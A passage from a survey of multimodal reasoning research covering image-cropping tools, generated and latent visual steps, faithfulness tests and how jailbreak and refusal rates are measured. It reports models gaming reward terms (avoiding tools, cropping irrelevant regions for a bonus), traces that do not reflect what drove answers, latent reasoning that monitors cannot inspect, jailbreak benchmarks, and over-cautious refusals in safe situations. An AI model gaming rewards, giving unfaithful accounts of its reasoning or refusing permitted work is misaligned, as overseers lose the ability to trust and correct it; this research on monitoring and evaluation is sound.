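- the operations did not repeat one another

Some of the remaining traces had valid operations that contributed nothing to the answer. ScienceOne AI removed the operations from these traces and kept the written reasoning, so that the model would also learn when it does not need a tool. Skipping this conversion lowered the HR-Bench 4K score only from 85.00 to 84.00, but lowered a medical score from 58.40 to 51.35 and a galaxy classification score from 42.45 to 34.73. The model had started calling tools on questions it could answer without them. Skipping the filters instead of the conversion lowered the HR-Bench 4K score to 80.25.

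The first reward for the reinforcement learning stage caused the opposite problem. It gave full marks for efficiency to any trace with no more than one call, so the model learned never to call a tool. Avoiding tools was also safer, because another part of the reward depended on whether the last crop contained enough information to answer. The revised reward is:

R = 0.5 · r_acc + 0.3 · r_con + 0.1 · r_tool + 0.1 · r_bonus

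Here r_acc is 1 for a correct answer, and r_con is a judge model's score for whether the reasoning supports the answer and the crop contains the evidence. The bonus r_bonus is 1 if the model calls a tool at least once. The efficiency score r_tool is 0 for no calls and 1 for one call, then falls to about 0.95 for two, 0.61 for four and 0 for eight. A response in the wrong format gets −1 whatever else it contains.

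This fixed the collapse, but the new reward is highest for exactly one call. Even on a question that needs no tool, the model loses 0.2 for making no calls but only 0.1 for making eight. That works against the lesson of the converted traces. The finished model still did very well on large images. It scored 93.50 on HR-Bench 8K and 92.70 on V*, compared with 77.00 and 86.91 for Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, the model it was trained from.

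### Generating an image as a step

Cropping and drawing start from a picture that already exists. Other problems concern a scene that has changed, such as a board after several moves. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Imagine while Reasoning in Space*, had a model generate a new picture after every written step. They call the method Multimodal Visualization-of-Thought, or MVoT. With x as the input, z_i as a written step and v_i as the picture that follows it, the model samples:

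v_i ~ P_θ(v_i | z_1, v_1, … , z_i)

z_i+1 ~ P_θ(z_i+1 | x, z_1, v_1, … , z_i, v_i)

Their model, Anole-7B, represents a picture as a sequence of tokens from a fixed list, so it can produce pictures in the same way as words. The usual training loss treats every wrong image token as equally wrong. Li and colleagues added a second loss:

L_D = Σ_i S_i · P(t_i)

P(t_i) contains the model's probabilities for each possible token at position i, and S_i contains the squared distance between each token and the correct one. If the correct token is blue, probability on red therefore adds much more to the loss than probability on a slightly wrong shade of blue. Without this loss, accuracy in the maze task fell from 92.95% to 74.68%, and the pictures often contained stray patterns.

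They tested the method on three grid games. In each, the model receives a layout and a list of moves and has to predict the outcome. In the maze, it names the final location. In MiniBehavior, it predicts whether an agent picks up a printer and puts it on a table. In FrozenLake, it predicts whether a character reaches the goal or falls into a hole.

| Anole-7B | Maze | MiniBehavior | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|---|
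| Answer only | 71.7% | 72.5% | 77.9% |
| Written steps with coordinates | 97.9% | 98.1% | 61.5% |
| Pictures in the training data, words only in the output | 86.8% | 84.1% | 64.6% |
| A generated picture after each step | 93.0% | 95.1% | 85.6% |

Written steps worked best in the two simpler games, where the model could describe the whole layout correctly. In FrozenLake, 90.8% of the errors in written reasoning came from wrong coordinates for the holes, much like the invented south pole in the magnet problem. Accuracy with written steps fell from 94.0% on a three-by-three grid to 39.1% on a six-by-six grid, while MVoT stayed above 83%. MVoT's pictures also helped GPT-4o, which scored 46.6% on FrozenLake with its own written reasoning alone and 80.2% when it also received the pictures.

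*Thinking with Generated Images* (2025) argues that models can solve mazes well without visual steps. The maze results support this, but the FrozenLake results do not. The training data is a bigger limitation. Li and colleagues used 5,000 to 7,000 examples per game. A simulator can supply the correct picture after every move in these games, but no such simulator exists for most questions about ordinary photographs.

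Gu, Hao and colleagues (2025) covered a wider range of tasks in *ThinkMorph*, with about 24,000 traces. They started with Bagel-7B, which can both read and generate images. In the traces, the model rearranges the pieces of a jigsaw, draws a route through a maze, puts a box around an object and highlights part of a chart. They trained one version on traces in words, one on traces in images and one on traces in both.

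| Bagel-7B | Maze routes | Jigsaws | V* | Charts | MMVP (visual details) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.8 | 35.0 | 55.5 | 62.1 | 70.3 |
| Words only | 49.2 | 63.5 | 56.0 | 81.7 | 76.3 |
| Images only | 85.5 | 61.3 | 58.6 | 73.1 | 73.0 |
| Words and images | 86.7 | 73.8 | 63.9 | 79.8 | 82.7 |

For maze routes, almost all of the benefit came from the images. For jigsaws, combining words and images was about ten points better than using either alone, since words can describe each piece and an image can show whether the pieces fit. Words alone were slightly better for charts, where the model had usually named the relevant values before it highlighted them. After training on mixed traces, the model sometimes dropped the images by itself. In one test, it did so in 5.3% of cases and was 81.25% accurate on those questions, compared with 73.96% when it used images for them.

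The model also produced edits that were not in its training data, most often enlarged views of a detail. Gu and colleagues count this as an emergent ability. Unlike a crop, which takes its pixels from the original file, a generated close-up of the street sign can contain only what the model has already encoded and what it guesses about the lettering. This may be one reason ThinkMorph gained less on V* than DeepEyes (8.4 points versus 18.9), although the two projects used different models and DeepEyes trained partly on data made for V*.

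### Visual steps that nobody can see

Generating a full picture uses computation on details that the answer does not need. Mirage, the system Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) present in *Machine Mental Imagery*, reasons without generating one. A model ordinarily turns its final internal vector, called the hidden state, into a word, and that word becomes the next input. Mirage can also output a special marker. For several steps after the marker, the hidden state itself becomes the next input, and then the model returns to words. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) notes that developers usually fix the number of these hidden-state inputs, called latent tokens, in advance.

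These vectors need a training target, since no one can write them by hand. Yang and colleagues trained Mirage as follows:

1. For each question they made a helper image, such as a maze with the correct route in red arrows, and had a larger model write a reasoning trace around it.
2. They encoded the helper image and averaged the result down to a few vectors. The model then learned to write the trace and, where the helper image belonged, to produce hidden states that point in the same direction as those vectors. The loss was L_1 = L_visual + γ · L_text, where γ is a weight.
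3. They dropped L_visual and trained only on the text, while the model used its own latent tokens. This let the tokens change in whatever way made the following words more accurate.
4. They applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

Mirage was tested on two grid-maze tasks, predicting the result of given moves and planning a safe route.

| Method | Predicting the result | Planning a route |
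|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| MVoT | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Fine-tuning on answers, with latent tokens | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| Fine-tuning on written traces | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning on written traces, with latent tokens | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| The same, followed by GRPO | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Latent tokens improved every version, by up to 11 points. But written reasoning made the model much worse at planning, and the best planner answered without it. MVoT had done well at following given moves in its own tests, but it did not do well at planning a route here.

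Some later projects instead train the latent tokens to match the output of a visual tool, such as a depth map. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Predictive Embeddings* (2026) points out that these models train with many latent tokens but produce only a few when they answer. *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* (2025) uses no helper images. Its training temporarily blocks the question and the answer from drawing on the image directly, so all visual information has to pass through the latent tokens. *Latent Sketchpad* (2025) adds a separate component to models such as Gemma 3 to generate the visual vectors.

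The latent tokens may carry little visual information. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that replacing them with meaningless ones did not change the accuracy of recent models. One reason is that the helper images in most datasets add little to the original picture, so models learn to ignore them. Another is that models do not predict the tokens precisely enough. Models did come to rely on the latent tokens when trained on a dataset where the tokens carried enough information to find the answer. In *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026), keeping only the markers that open and close the latent section preserved 78% to 100% of the gain in several settings. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the format and from how the markers redirect the model's attention to the image.

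*Multimodal Continuous Reasoning via Asymmetric Mutual Variational Learning* (2026) reports a more favourable result, in which latent tokens respond to the parts of the image relevant to the question. The findings are compatible, since a token can respond to the right region without affecting the answer. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (September 2026) found that latent tokens barely changed when an edit to the image changed the correct answer. The paper's remedy, training the tokens to distinguish relevant visual evidence from mismatched evidence, improved models with up to 235 billion parameters. The weakness may therefore lie in how developers have trained latent tokens so far.

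### Cost, tasks and what a person can read

| | Image operations | Generated images | Latent tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added cost | One program run and one newly encoded image per call | One complete image per step | A few vectors |
| Best suited to | Small details in large images, diagrams that need extra lines | Layouts that change with each move, jigsaws | Spatial puzzles, though the source of the gains is uncertain |
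| What a person can read | Words, code or coordinates, and the resulting image | Words and pictures | Words only |

Latent tokens take the least compute of the three, but *DeepLatent* (2026) describes existing latent methods as less competitive than tools and limited in the visual information they retain. Image operations have the strongest results on photographs. Every returned image stays in the context for the rest of the trace, so the compute they take depends on how well training has discouraged useless calls.

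Su and colleagues describe latent reasoning as efficient but less transparent, and visible images as easier to analyse. Among visible images, crops are more trustworthy than generated pictures because a person can compare a crop with the original photograph. A generated picture may show the move at which the model lost track of the layout, but it can also contain convincing details that were never in the photograph.

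These differences also affect how developers can monitor a trace for harmful content. A filter could inspect each crop or generated picture as well as the text. With latent tokens, it could inspect only the surrounding text, unless it could interpret the vectors.

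## Checking that the reasoning rests on the image

A visual trace is poorly grounded if it describes something the image does not show, and unfaithful if it does not reflect what determined the answer.

The magnet rationale from Multimodal-CoT was faithful but not grounded, because the model invented a south pole and this led directly to the wrong answer. A rationale can also be grounded but not faithful. For example, a model might crop a street sign and copy out the name correctly when it could already read the sign in the full photograph. If it would give the same answer after cropping the pavement instead, the crop of the sign had no effect on the answer.

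Researchers do not use these words consistently. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) uses "visual faithfulness" to mean grounding, or whether each step matches the image. It adds that accurate steps can lead to a wrong answer and misreadings can lead to a correct one, so final-answer accuracy cannot measure grounding.

### Four tests and their limits

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
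|---|---|---|
| Compare accuracy with and without the trace | Whether producing a trace helps on average | Whether a particular trace is accurate, or why it helped |
| Remove, blank or swap the original image | Whether the answer depends on the image | Whether the model read the image correctly |
| Corrupt a written step or an intermediate image | Whether the answer depends on that step | Whether the original step was accurate |
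| Check each stated observation against the picture | Whether the trace is grounded | Whether the observation affected the answer |

Removing the image is a sensible first check, because a question that a model can answer from the wording alone reveals little about its use of images. Checking the model's stated observations requires a person or a judge model that reads the image reliably.

Corrupting a reasoning step is the most direct test of faithfulness, but the result is hard to interpret if the answer stays the same. The model may have ignored the step, or it may have gotten the same information elsewhere. For example, if the experimenter replaces the crop of a street sign but keeps the later sentence that names the street, the model can copy the name from that sentence.

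### Swapping the crops

In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) corrupted the reasoning traces of DeepEyes and of Pixel-Reasoner, another model that crops images while it reasons. To corrupt the text, they had GPT-4o insert small mistakes. To corrupt the images, they replaced each crop with one from another part of the image that barely overlapped it. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, counting only responses that contained a crop.

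| Model | V*, altered text | V*, wrong crop | HR-Bench 8K, altered text | HR-Bench 8K, wrong crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −13.09 | −1.05 | −9.00 | +0.12 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −8.20 | −1.64 | −3.16 | −0.55 |
| Model trained with their new reward | −17.80 | −3.66 | −16.88 | −1.66 |

For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, a wrong crop had no statistically significant effects. Liu, Pan and colleagues conclude that the models largely ignore their crops. The test does not fully support this because, when they changed the crop, they left the original image and anything the model had already written about the correct crop in the context.

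Their grounding check avoids that problem. They asked GPT-4o whether the crops supported the model's answer, and whether the crops alone were enough to answer the question correctly. On V*, DeepEyes's crops supported its answer in 50.0% of cases and were sufficient in 59.4%. The figures for Pixel-Reasoner were 26.2% and 41.0%. They attribute these low rates to rewards like DeepEyes's bonus, which does not depend on what the crop shows.

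Their new reward adds a third term to those for accuracy and format:

R = r_acc + r_format + α · r_s · r_m

Here r_s is 1 if a separate model can answer correctly from the crops alone and 0 otherwise, r_m is larger when the crops are smaller than the group's average, and α is a weight. Without r_m, the model learned to take very large crops, sometimes of the whole image. With the full reward, the crops were sufficient in 75.9% of cases on V*, far more often than Pixel-Reasoner's. But a wrong crop lowered the score by only 3.66 points, compared with 1.64 for Pixel-Reasoner. The training improved grounding much more than it increased the measured effect of the crops on the answer.

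*VBVR-Pro* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in models that generate images. Removing or corrupting an intermediate image disrupted later steps considerably more than removing or contradicting the text. These models give their final answer as an image, which may explain why they depend more on earlier images.

### See2Think: useful images and influential ones

In *See2Think*, Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of leftover text by letting the model continue reasoning after it received a wrong image. They assembled 1,200 problems in 12 categories, six with diagrams and other 2D images, two with 3D scenes and four with real-world scenes. To screen out problems that did not need the picture, they had one model write a detailed caption and gave a second model only the question and caption. They dropped any problem that the second model solved in at least three of five attempts.

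They then tested four models in four settings. In the first, the model reasoned in words. In the second, it specified edits to the image, such as highlighting an object or adding a line, but received no edited image. In the third, a separate rendering tool made the edit and returned the result. In the fourth, the model received a natural-looking image that was relevant to the task but wrong.

| Model | Words only | Edits planned | Edited image returned | Wrong image returned |
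|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Only o3 did best when it received edited images, by 0.3 points. GPT-5.5 did 5.6 points worse with them than with words alone. Almost all of this loss came from geometry, where accuracy fell from 81% to 46%, and spatial puzzles, where it fell from 69% to 41%.

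The edited images were often wrong. A judge model scored one key step in each trace from 0 to 1. The four models averaged 0.96 to 0.99 for choosing a relevant edit, but 0.59 to 0.63 for whether the returned image showed that edit correctly. When the edit was completely wrong, returning the image lowered accuracy by 6.1 points on 2D problems and 9.3 points on 3D scenes, compared with only planning the edit. When the edit was fully correct, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on 2D problems and rose by 0.3 points on 3D scenes. Correct images avoided most of the harm but gave little or no benefit, so poor rendering is not the only reason the images failed to help.

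The deliberately wrong images test whether the models depend on the images they receive. In 3D scenes, these images lowered accuracy by an average of 13.6 points compared with the intended edits. The difference was only 0.1 points for 2D problems and 0.4 points for real-world scenes. But the wrong images changed the answer to between 32.7% and 54.2% of all problems, depending on the model. Accuracy can stay nearly the same when many answers change, because some change from one wrong answer to another and gains on some problems can cancel losses on others. Some answers may also have changed by chance, because a model can answer the same problem differently when it runs again.

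An intermediate image can therefore influence an answer without making it more accurate. A researcher who compares only accuracy with and without images would miss that influence.

The scores for individual steps are approximate. Two people reviewed 240 traces and considered at least 92.9% of the judge's ratings reasonable or partly reasonable. They found only 70.2% of its ratings fully reasonable on whether the image showed the requested edit. The quality of the wrong images also varied, which affects the size of the drop in accuracy.

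### Supplied images and generated ones

See2Think's rendering errors make it hard to tell how much a model would gain from good intermediate images. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *When Visualizing is the First Step to Reasoning*, supplied such images in MIRA, a benchmark with 546 problems of 20 types and 936 intermediate images that people prepared. In one type, a die rolls across a board, and the model has to add up the values that land face down.

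They compared direct answers, written steps, and written steps with the prepared images.

| Model | Direct answer | Written steps | Written steps and supplied images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.5% | 17.2% | 25.9% |
| o3 | 16.4% | 14.1% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.9% | 13.8% | 18.9% |
| Average of 15 proprietary models | 13.3% | 13.3% | 18.0% |

Written steps made no difference on average, while adding the images raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Most of the benefit was in physics, where average accuracy rose from 20.7% to 40.0%. On puzzles it rose only from 9.1% to 10.5%. Written instructions tailored to each type of problem, without the images, added 1.4 points.

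These gains show how models perform with help, since the supplied images contain part of the solution. In one problem, the model has to count the red dots where two regions overlap. GPT-5 failed when it tried to work out the boundaries in words, but succeeded when given an image with the boundaries drawn. This does not show that GPT-5 could draw them itself. Across all the problems, it still got about three quarters wrong with the supplied images.

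In *MENTISOCULI*, Zeller, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026) had models generate their own images. Their benchmark has five kinds of puzzle, including paper folding, fitting shapes into an outline and sliding tiles, each at five levels of difficulty. In Rush Hour, the model has to free a red vehicle from a crowded car park by moving the others. The vehicles stand at odd angles and do not line up with a grid, so the layout is hard to describe briefly in words.

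Versions of Gemini that generated images during their reasoning generally did no better than the corresponding text-only versions, and often did worse. To find out why, Zeller and colleagues replaced the generated images with correct ones. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, so errors in the generated images were part of the problem. With correct images, the models did much better than the text-only versions at fitting shapes, but only matched them on the two folding tasks. On the remaining tasks, they did not reliably beat chance even with correct images, so they also had trouble using the images.

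When Zeller and colleagues described Rush Hour in text, with exact coordinates and dimensions for every vehicle, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 did about as well as people who saw the picture, so the difficulty was not mainly in planning the moves. When GPT-5.1 was given the picture, its high reasoning setting used 13 times as many tokens on average, with almost no change in accuracy.

They also compared the moves in image-only outputs with those in written answers to the same Rush Hour puzzles. Even at the easiest level, of the puzzles a model solved in either form, it solved about half in only one. This mismatch was more common for Gemini 3's image version than for the weaker Gemini 2.5 version. A correct sequence of pictures may therefore be a poor guide to how the model reached its written answer.

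### Longer traces and invented details

Tian and colleagues found that accuracy on visual questions can fall late in a long trace. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, examined whether reasoning models also invent more visual details. They compared eight reasoning models with their Qwen2.5-VL base models on five perception benchmarks. All eight did worse than their base models. One reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. Another, after a long trace, wrongly concluded that a shoe was already tied.

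Models trained only with reinforcement learning lost less than those that had first imitated reasoning traces. On a benchmark that Liu, Xu and colleagues built from existing datasets, MM-Eureka-7B scored 62.0% on perception and 54.0% on reasoning, while R1-Onevision-7B scored 55.7% and 44.2%. This fits the suspicion that imitation can teach a model to write as if it were using the image when it isn't. But they did not retrain any models under controlled conditions, so differences in training data could also explain the result. All the models came from the Qwen2.5-VL family.

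To study length within a single model, they changed its internal state while it was reasoning:

S_new = S + α · (S_long − S_short)

S is the state at a given layer, and S_long and S_short are its averages over long and short traces. A positive α lengthens the trace and a negative one shortens it. As traces grew longer, accuracy generally rose and then fell, peaking at shorter lengths on perception tasks than on reasoning tasks. Leaving the reasoning section empty gave worse results than ordinary reasoning on both kinds of task. More thinking can therefore help perception, but too much can hurt it. The method alters the internal state directly, so it may change more than the trace's length.

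They summarise the trade-off as the area under a curve:

RH-AUC = Σ_i (R_i+1 − R_i) · (H_i+1 + H_i) / 2

R_i is accuracy on reasoning questions and H_i is accuracy on perception questions, both measured at the same trace length and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The pairs are ordered by increasing R. A larger area under the curve of H against R means that a model keeps more of its perception accuracy as its reasoning improves. Ocean-R1-7B scored 0.63, the highest of the nine models listed, while MM-Eureka-7B scored 0.55 and R1-Onevision-7B scored 0.46.

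Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the errors to falling attention to the image. In longer traces, the models gave less weight to image tokens and more to the instruction. This is suggestive, but attention to the image could also be low late in a trace because the trace already contains the necessary visual information. Swapping the image partway through would test the explanation more directly.

Later researchers call the problem visual forgetting. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) addresses it in video by repeating frames. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reviews other methods that supply the image again at important points in the trace. *Remember-R1* (2026) notes that this adds computation to each answer, and instead uses reinforcement learning on the original trace. None of these methods can restore details that the model never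 perceived. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) concludes from its failed cases that processing the image again is unlikely to help when the model's initial perception is inadequate.

The kind of reasoning may matter as well as the length. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Models* (2026) found that invented text arises mainly in associative steps, where the model moves from what is in the picture to related ideas. *HalluWorld* (2026) compared thinking and non-thinking variants of two Claude models. With thinking, Opus 4.6's perceptual errors fell from 3.7% to 1.7%, but its errors about cause and effect rose from 20.1% to 25.2%. Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The models could answer the perceptual questions by reading the supplied context carefully, so this improvement may not apply to photographs.

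### How well current models see

Current models answer most easy visual questions correctly, but not consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and variants.

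Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. Kelly and colleagues built the benchmark from questions that at least one of five models had failed in four attempts and that a person would be surprised to see a model get wrong, so these figures don't measure how often models fail easy questions in general. Still, they show that very capable models make basic visual errors that more reasoning often does not correct.

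Other recent benchmarks locate the weakness more precisely. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 failed attempts at intuitive visual reasoning questions and attributed 53% to perception, 41% to inferring things the image does not show directly, and only 5% to abstract reasoning. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra ranked first outright in 11 of 21 perceptual abilities but trailed Qwen-3.8-Max in judging colour. Before GPT-6 Astra was added to the comparison, all eight models had failed the same 16% of questions in all three runs.

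Vision-language models do much worse when a task requires them to look at an image repeatedly. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), people averaged 96.1% on tasks such as counting connected regions, while GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%. These results date from July, and newer models may do better.

Larger models and more detailed image encoding may remove many perceptual errors that longer traces do not, so perception is not necessarily harder to fix than reasoning. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) estimated how much error would remain if model size and the number of image tokens grew without limit. The remaining error averaged 0.155 for reasoning tasks and 0.073 for perception tasks, although the median was 0.001 for both.

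### Reading a trace to judge safety

Safety reviewers often read traces to learn why a model complied or refused. A model might write in its trace that a photograph shows a weapon and that it should therefore decline. This statement is weak evidence of the cause unless changing it, or replacing the weapon in the photograph with a harmless object, also changes the decision. The experiments above used questions with correct answers, so they do not establish how much refusals depend on the trace. In text-only models, Ri and colleagues could often predict a refusal before any visible thinking began, so the written reasoning may not determine the decision.

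Checking the trace against the image can still help identify the kind of failure. A model that describes a weapon as a toy and then complies may have misread the picture, and it might have refused if it had recognised the weapon. A model that correctly names the weapon and complies anyway has a problem with refusal. More safety training is a natural response to the refusal problem but may do little to fix the misreading. This diagnosis is provisional because the written description might not have determined the decision. If the model reasons in latent tokens, a reviewer may have no description to check. The answer also needs its own review, because a model can write a cautious trace and then give a harmful answer.

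## Measuring refusals with and without reasoning

To find out whether reasoning weakens refusals, researchers give the same harmful requests to two versions of a model that differ only in their reasoning, then compare the attack success rates. They have to decide which versions to compare, which requests to use, which part of the output to score and how to judge it. Any of these decisions can produce a difference in attack success rates that isn't caused by reasoning.

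Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give a common formula for the attack success rate, which amounts to:

ASR = (1/n) · Σ_i 1[ the judge labels at least one of the K responses to request i harmful ]

Here n is the number of requests, K is the number of attempts at each, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The result is a share of requests, not of responses, so it tends to rise with K. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. Both versions of the model therefore need the same number of attempts.

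### Choosing what to compare

| Comparison | Question it answers | What else can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and reasoning model | Does training for reasoning weaken refusals? | Training data, later safety training |
| Thinking on and off, same weights | Does switching reasoning on weaken refusals? | Length of the output, room left for the answer |
| Two kinds of trace, same model | Does a longer or more visual trace weaken refusals? | Amount of text and number of images in the context |

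With a trained model that can answer both with and without a trace, such as VisReason's, researchers can split the total change into two parts:

A_trace − A_original = (A_direct − A_original) + (A_trace − A_direct)

A_original is the original model's attack success rate, A_direct is the trained model's rate when it answers directly, and A_trace is the trained model's rate when it reasons first. If these rates were 20%, 30% and 27%, training would have raised the attack success rate by 10 points and the reasoning trace would have lowered it by 3. Comparing only A_original and A_trace would show a 7-point increase and miss the reduction from the trace. The method works only if the trained model answers directly when told to, and Jiang and colleagues found that several reasoning models did not.

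*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the effect of reasoning using several pairs of models. One pair is Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, which uses the same weights. Another is the thinking and non-thinking versions of Qwen3-VL-235B, which have separate weights.

A tight limit on output length can also make a reasoning model look safer than it is. If reasoning counts towards the limit, it can leave no room for an answer, and an empty answer contains nothing harmful. In *EviSafe* (Li and Liu, 2026), most models could write up to 512 tokens in an ordinary response, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose reasoning counted towards the limit, could write up to 4,096.

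### Choosing the requests

Openly harmful questions provide a baseline, and four benchmarks test whether a model still refuses when the request comes as a jailbreak. *MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 1,680 questions in 13 scenarios, each paired with three images related to its subject, for a total of 5,040 pairs. FigStep presents the harmful instruction as text in an image. HADES uses specially made images to hide and intensify the harmful intent. JailBreakV includes jailbreaks first developed for text-only models.

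The 13 scenarios in MM-SafetyBench vary in how harmful they are. Five cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health questions, where even an ordinary answer can count as a failure. On the text-only questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B, an early open model, had an average attack success rate of 88.4% in these five scenarios, 11.4% in the other eight, and 41.0% over all 13. The choice of scenarios can therefore move the average by tens of points. Some papers leave scenarios out, such as *Eyes Closed, Safety On* (2024), which reports its main results on only eight because even text-only models did poorly on the rest. Any harm from reasoning is also hard to detect in scenarios where the rate is already near 100%.

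Some supposedly harmful requests are harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined ten requests from a published text benchmark that were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, might do so in seven and clearly would not in two. Shi and colleagues kept only 430 pairs from MM-SafetyBench when they built MME-Safety, discarding those whose image and text did not convey the intended danger.

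Two further benchmarks test whether a model detects danger that arises only from an image and text together. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024) introduced SIUO, in which the image and the question are each harmless, but a straightforward answer to the two together would be unsafe. To respond safely, a model has to interpret the image and question together, draw on the relevant facts and norms, and reason about the consequences.

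*Multimodal Situational Safety* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces MSSBench, a benchmark of 1,960 text-image pairs, half with a safe image and half with an unsafe one. For instance, a question about lighting a barbecue is harmless with a photograph of a garden but dangerous with one of a closed garage. A model that helps with everything scores 100% on the safe half and 0% on the unsafe half, an average of 50%. A model that objects to everything has the same average, so researchers need to report the score for each half. In the paper's experiments, reasoning explicitly about safety raised models' average score but made them over-cautious in safe situations.

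Reasoning might improve results on SIUO and MSSBench but worsen them on jailbreaks, so a study that tests only one kind of request could miss one of these effects.

### Scoring the trace, the answer or both

Researchers can compare only the final answers when they test a model with thinking on and off, because the model writes no reasoning trace when thinking is off. The trace still needs its own score if users or other programs can read it, since it may contain harmful details that the answer leaves out.

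Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, published a benchmark in August for detecting unsafe content at each stage. They built it in four steps:

1. They sampled 1,993 written prompts in English and Chinese, 57% of which were unsafe.
2. Four models wrote a trace and an answer for each prompt. Two were Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, and the others were copies of them that someone had edited to suppress refusals.
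3. Three larger models labelled every prompt, trace and answer as safe or unsafe and copied out the passage that justified the label. The majority label won.
4. A program checked that the copied passage really appeared in the text. If no model in the majority had supplied a genuine passage, people labelled the item instead.

In the finished dataset, 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers are unsafe. Half of the models had their refusals suppressed, so these figures do not estimate how ordinary models behave. Wu, Chen and colleagues dropped cases with a missing trace or answer, which left 5,000 of a possible 7,972. If long traces were more likely to be cut off, the dataset contains too few of them.

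They then tested 18 guard models, which are classifiers that label content as safe or unsafe, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged items that are unsafe, and recall, the share of unsafe items that the guard model flags. The average F1 was 75.8% for prompts, 70.5% for answers and 66.3% for traces. The best guard model on traces scored 84.3%, missing 13.7% of unsafe traces and wrongly flagging 15.8% of safe ones, but the passages it cited as the reason had only a 14.9% overlap with the reference passages. A guard model that works well on answers may therefore work less well on traces, though the reference labels come mostly from models and contain some errors.

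Labelling a trace also requires a rule about what counts as unsafe, because a model may have to describe a danger before it refuses. In one of Shi and colleagues' cases, the trace listed the improper methods the user had asked about, but the model then refused and suggested legal alternatives. The trace was labelled "harmful" and the answer "safe". A stricter or looser rule for traces could change how often the labels for the trace and the answer differ. TRACE contains no images, so it doesn't test whether guard models can judge the crops and drawings in a visual trace.

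### Telling a safe answer from a confused one

Suppose a model misreads the image in a harmful request and writes about something unrelated. The answer contains nothing harmful, so the attack success rate counts it as a success for safety, although the model never recognised the danger. Shi and colleagues therefore score four properties of each response in MME-Safety, which has 3,801 pairs of images and text:

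Relevance rate = (1/N) · Σ rel_i

Harm rate = (1/N) · Σ harm_i

Average severity = (1/N_harm) · Σ harm_i · 10 · s_i

Refusal rate = (1/N) · Σ ref_i

N is the number of responses and N_harm is the number of harmful ones. rel_i, harm_i and ref_i are 1 if response i is relevant, is harmful or contains a refusal, respectively, and 0 otherwise. The severity s_i runs from 0 to 10. A refusal counts as relevant unless its stated reason has nothing to do with the request. The harm and refusal rates don't have to add up to 100%, since a confused answer is neither harmful nor a refusal, and a response can refuse and still include harmful details.

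Confusion was common when the danger was hard to see. Among requests with harmless-looking text, the share of relevant answers fell from 93% to 50.8% as the images also looked more harmless.

This matters for the open question because reasoning can help a model understand a request. For example, a model given 100 harmful requests might produce 60 relevant responses without reasoning, 12 of them harmful, and 90 with reasoning, 18 of them harmful. The harm rate rises from 12% to 18%, but 20% of the relevant responses are harmful in both cases. The model is more dangerous to use with reasoning, but its refusals may be no weaker. Researchers can check this by comparing the two conditions only on requests the model understood in both.

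Average severity needs similar care because it covers only harmful responses. If a model stops giving mildly harmful answers but still gives a few very harmful ones, its average severity rises even though it does less harm overall. Shi and colleagues combine the measures, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1, into an overall score:

Overall = 100 · [ relevance + (1 − harm · severity) + refusal ] / 3

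This formula penalises confusion, since a model whose answers are all irrelevant and harmless scores 33. But the benchmark contains no harmless requests, so a model can score 100 by refusing everything for relevant reasons.

For EviSafe, Li and Liu made 2,452 altered versions of 1,181 scenarios, many of which remove the evidence that made the original dangerous. A model that refuses because of an alarming word, without understanding the situation, may still refuse these safe versions. The 11 models tested got both versions right in only 30.4% to 58.4% of the pairs where the right response changed from refusing or warning to helping.

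### Choosing a judge

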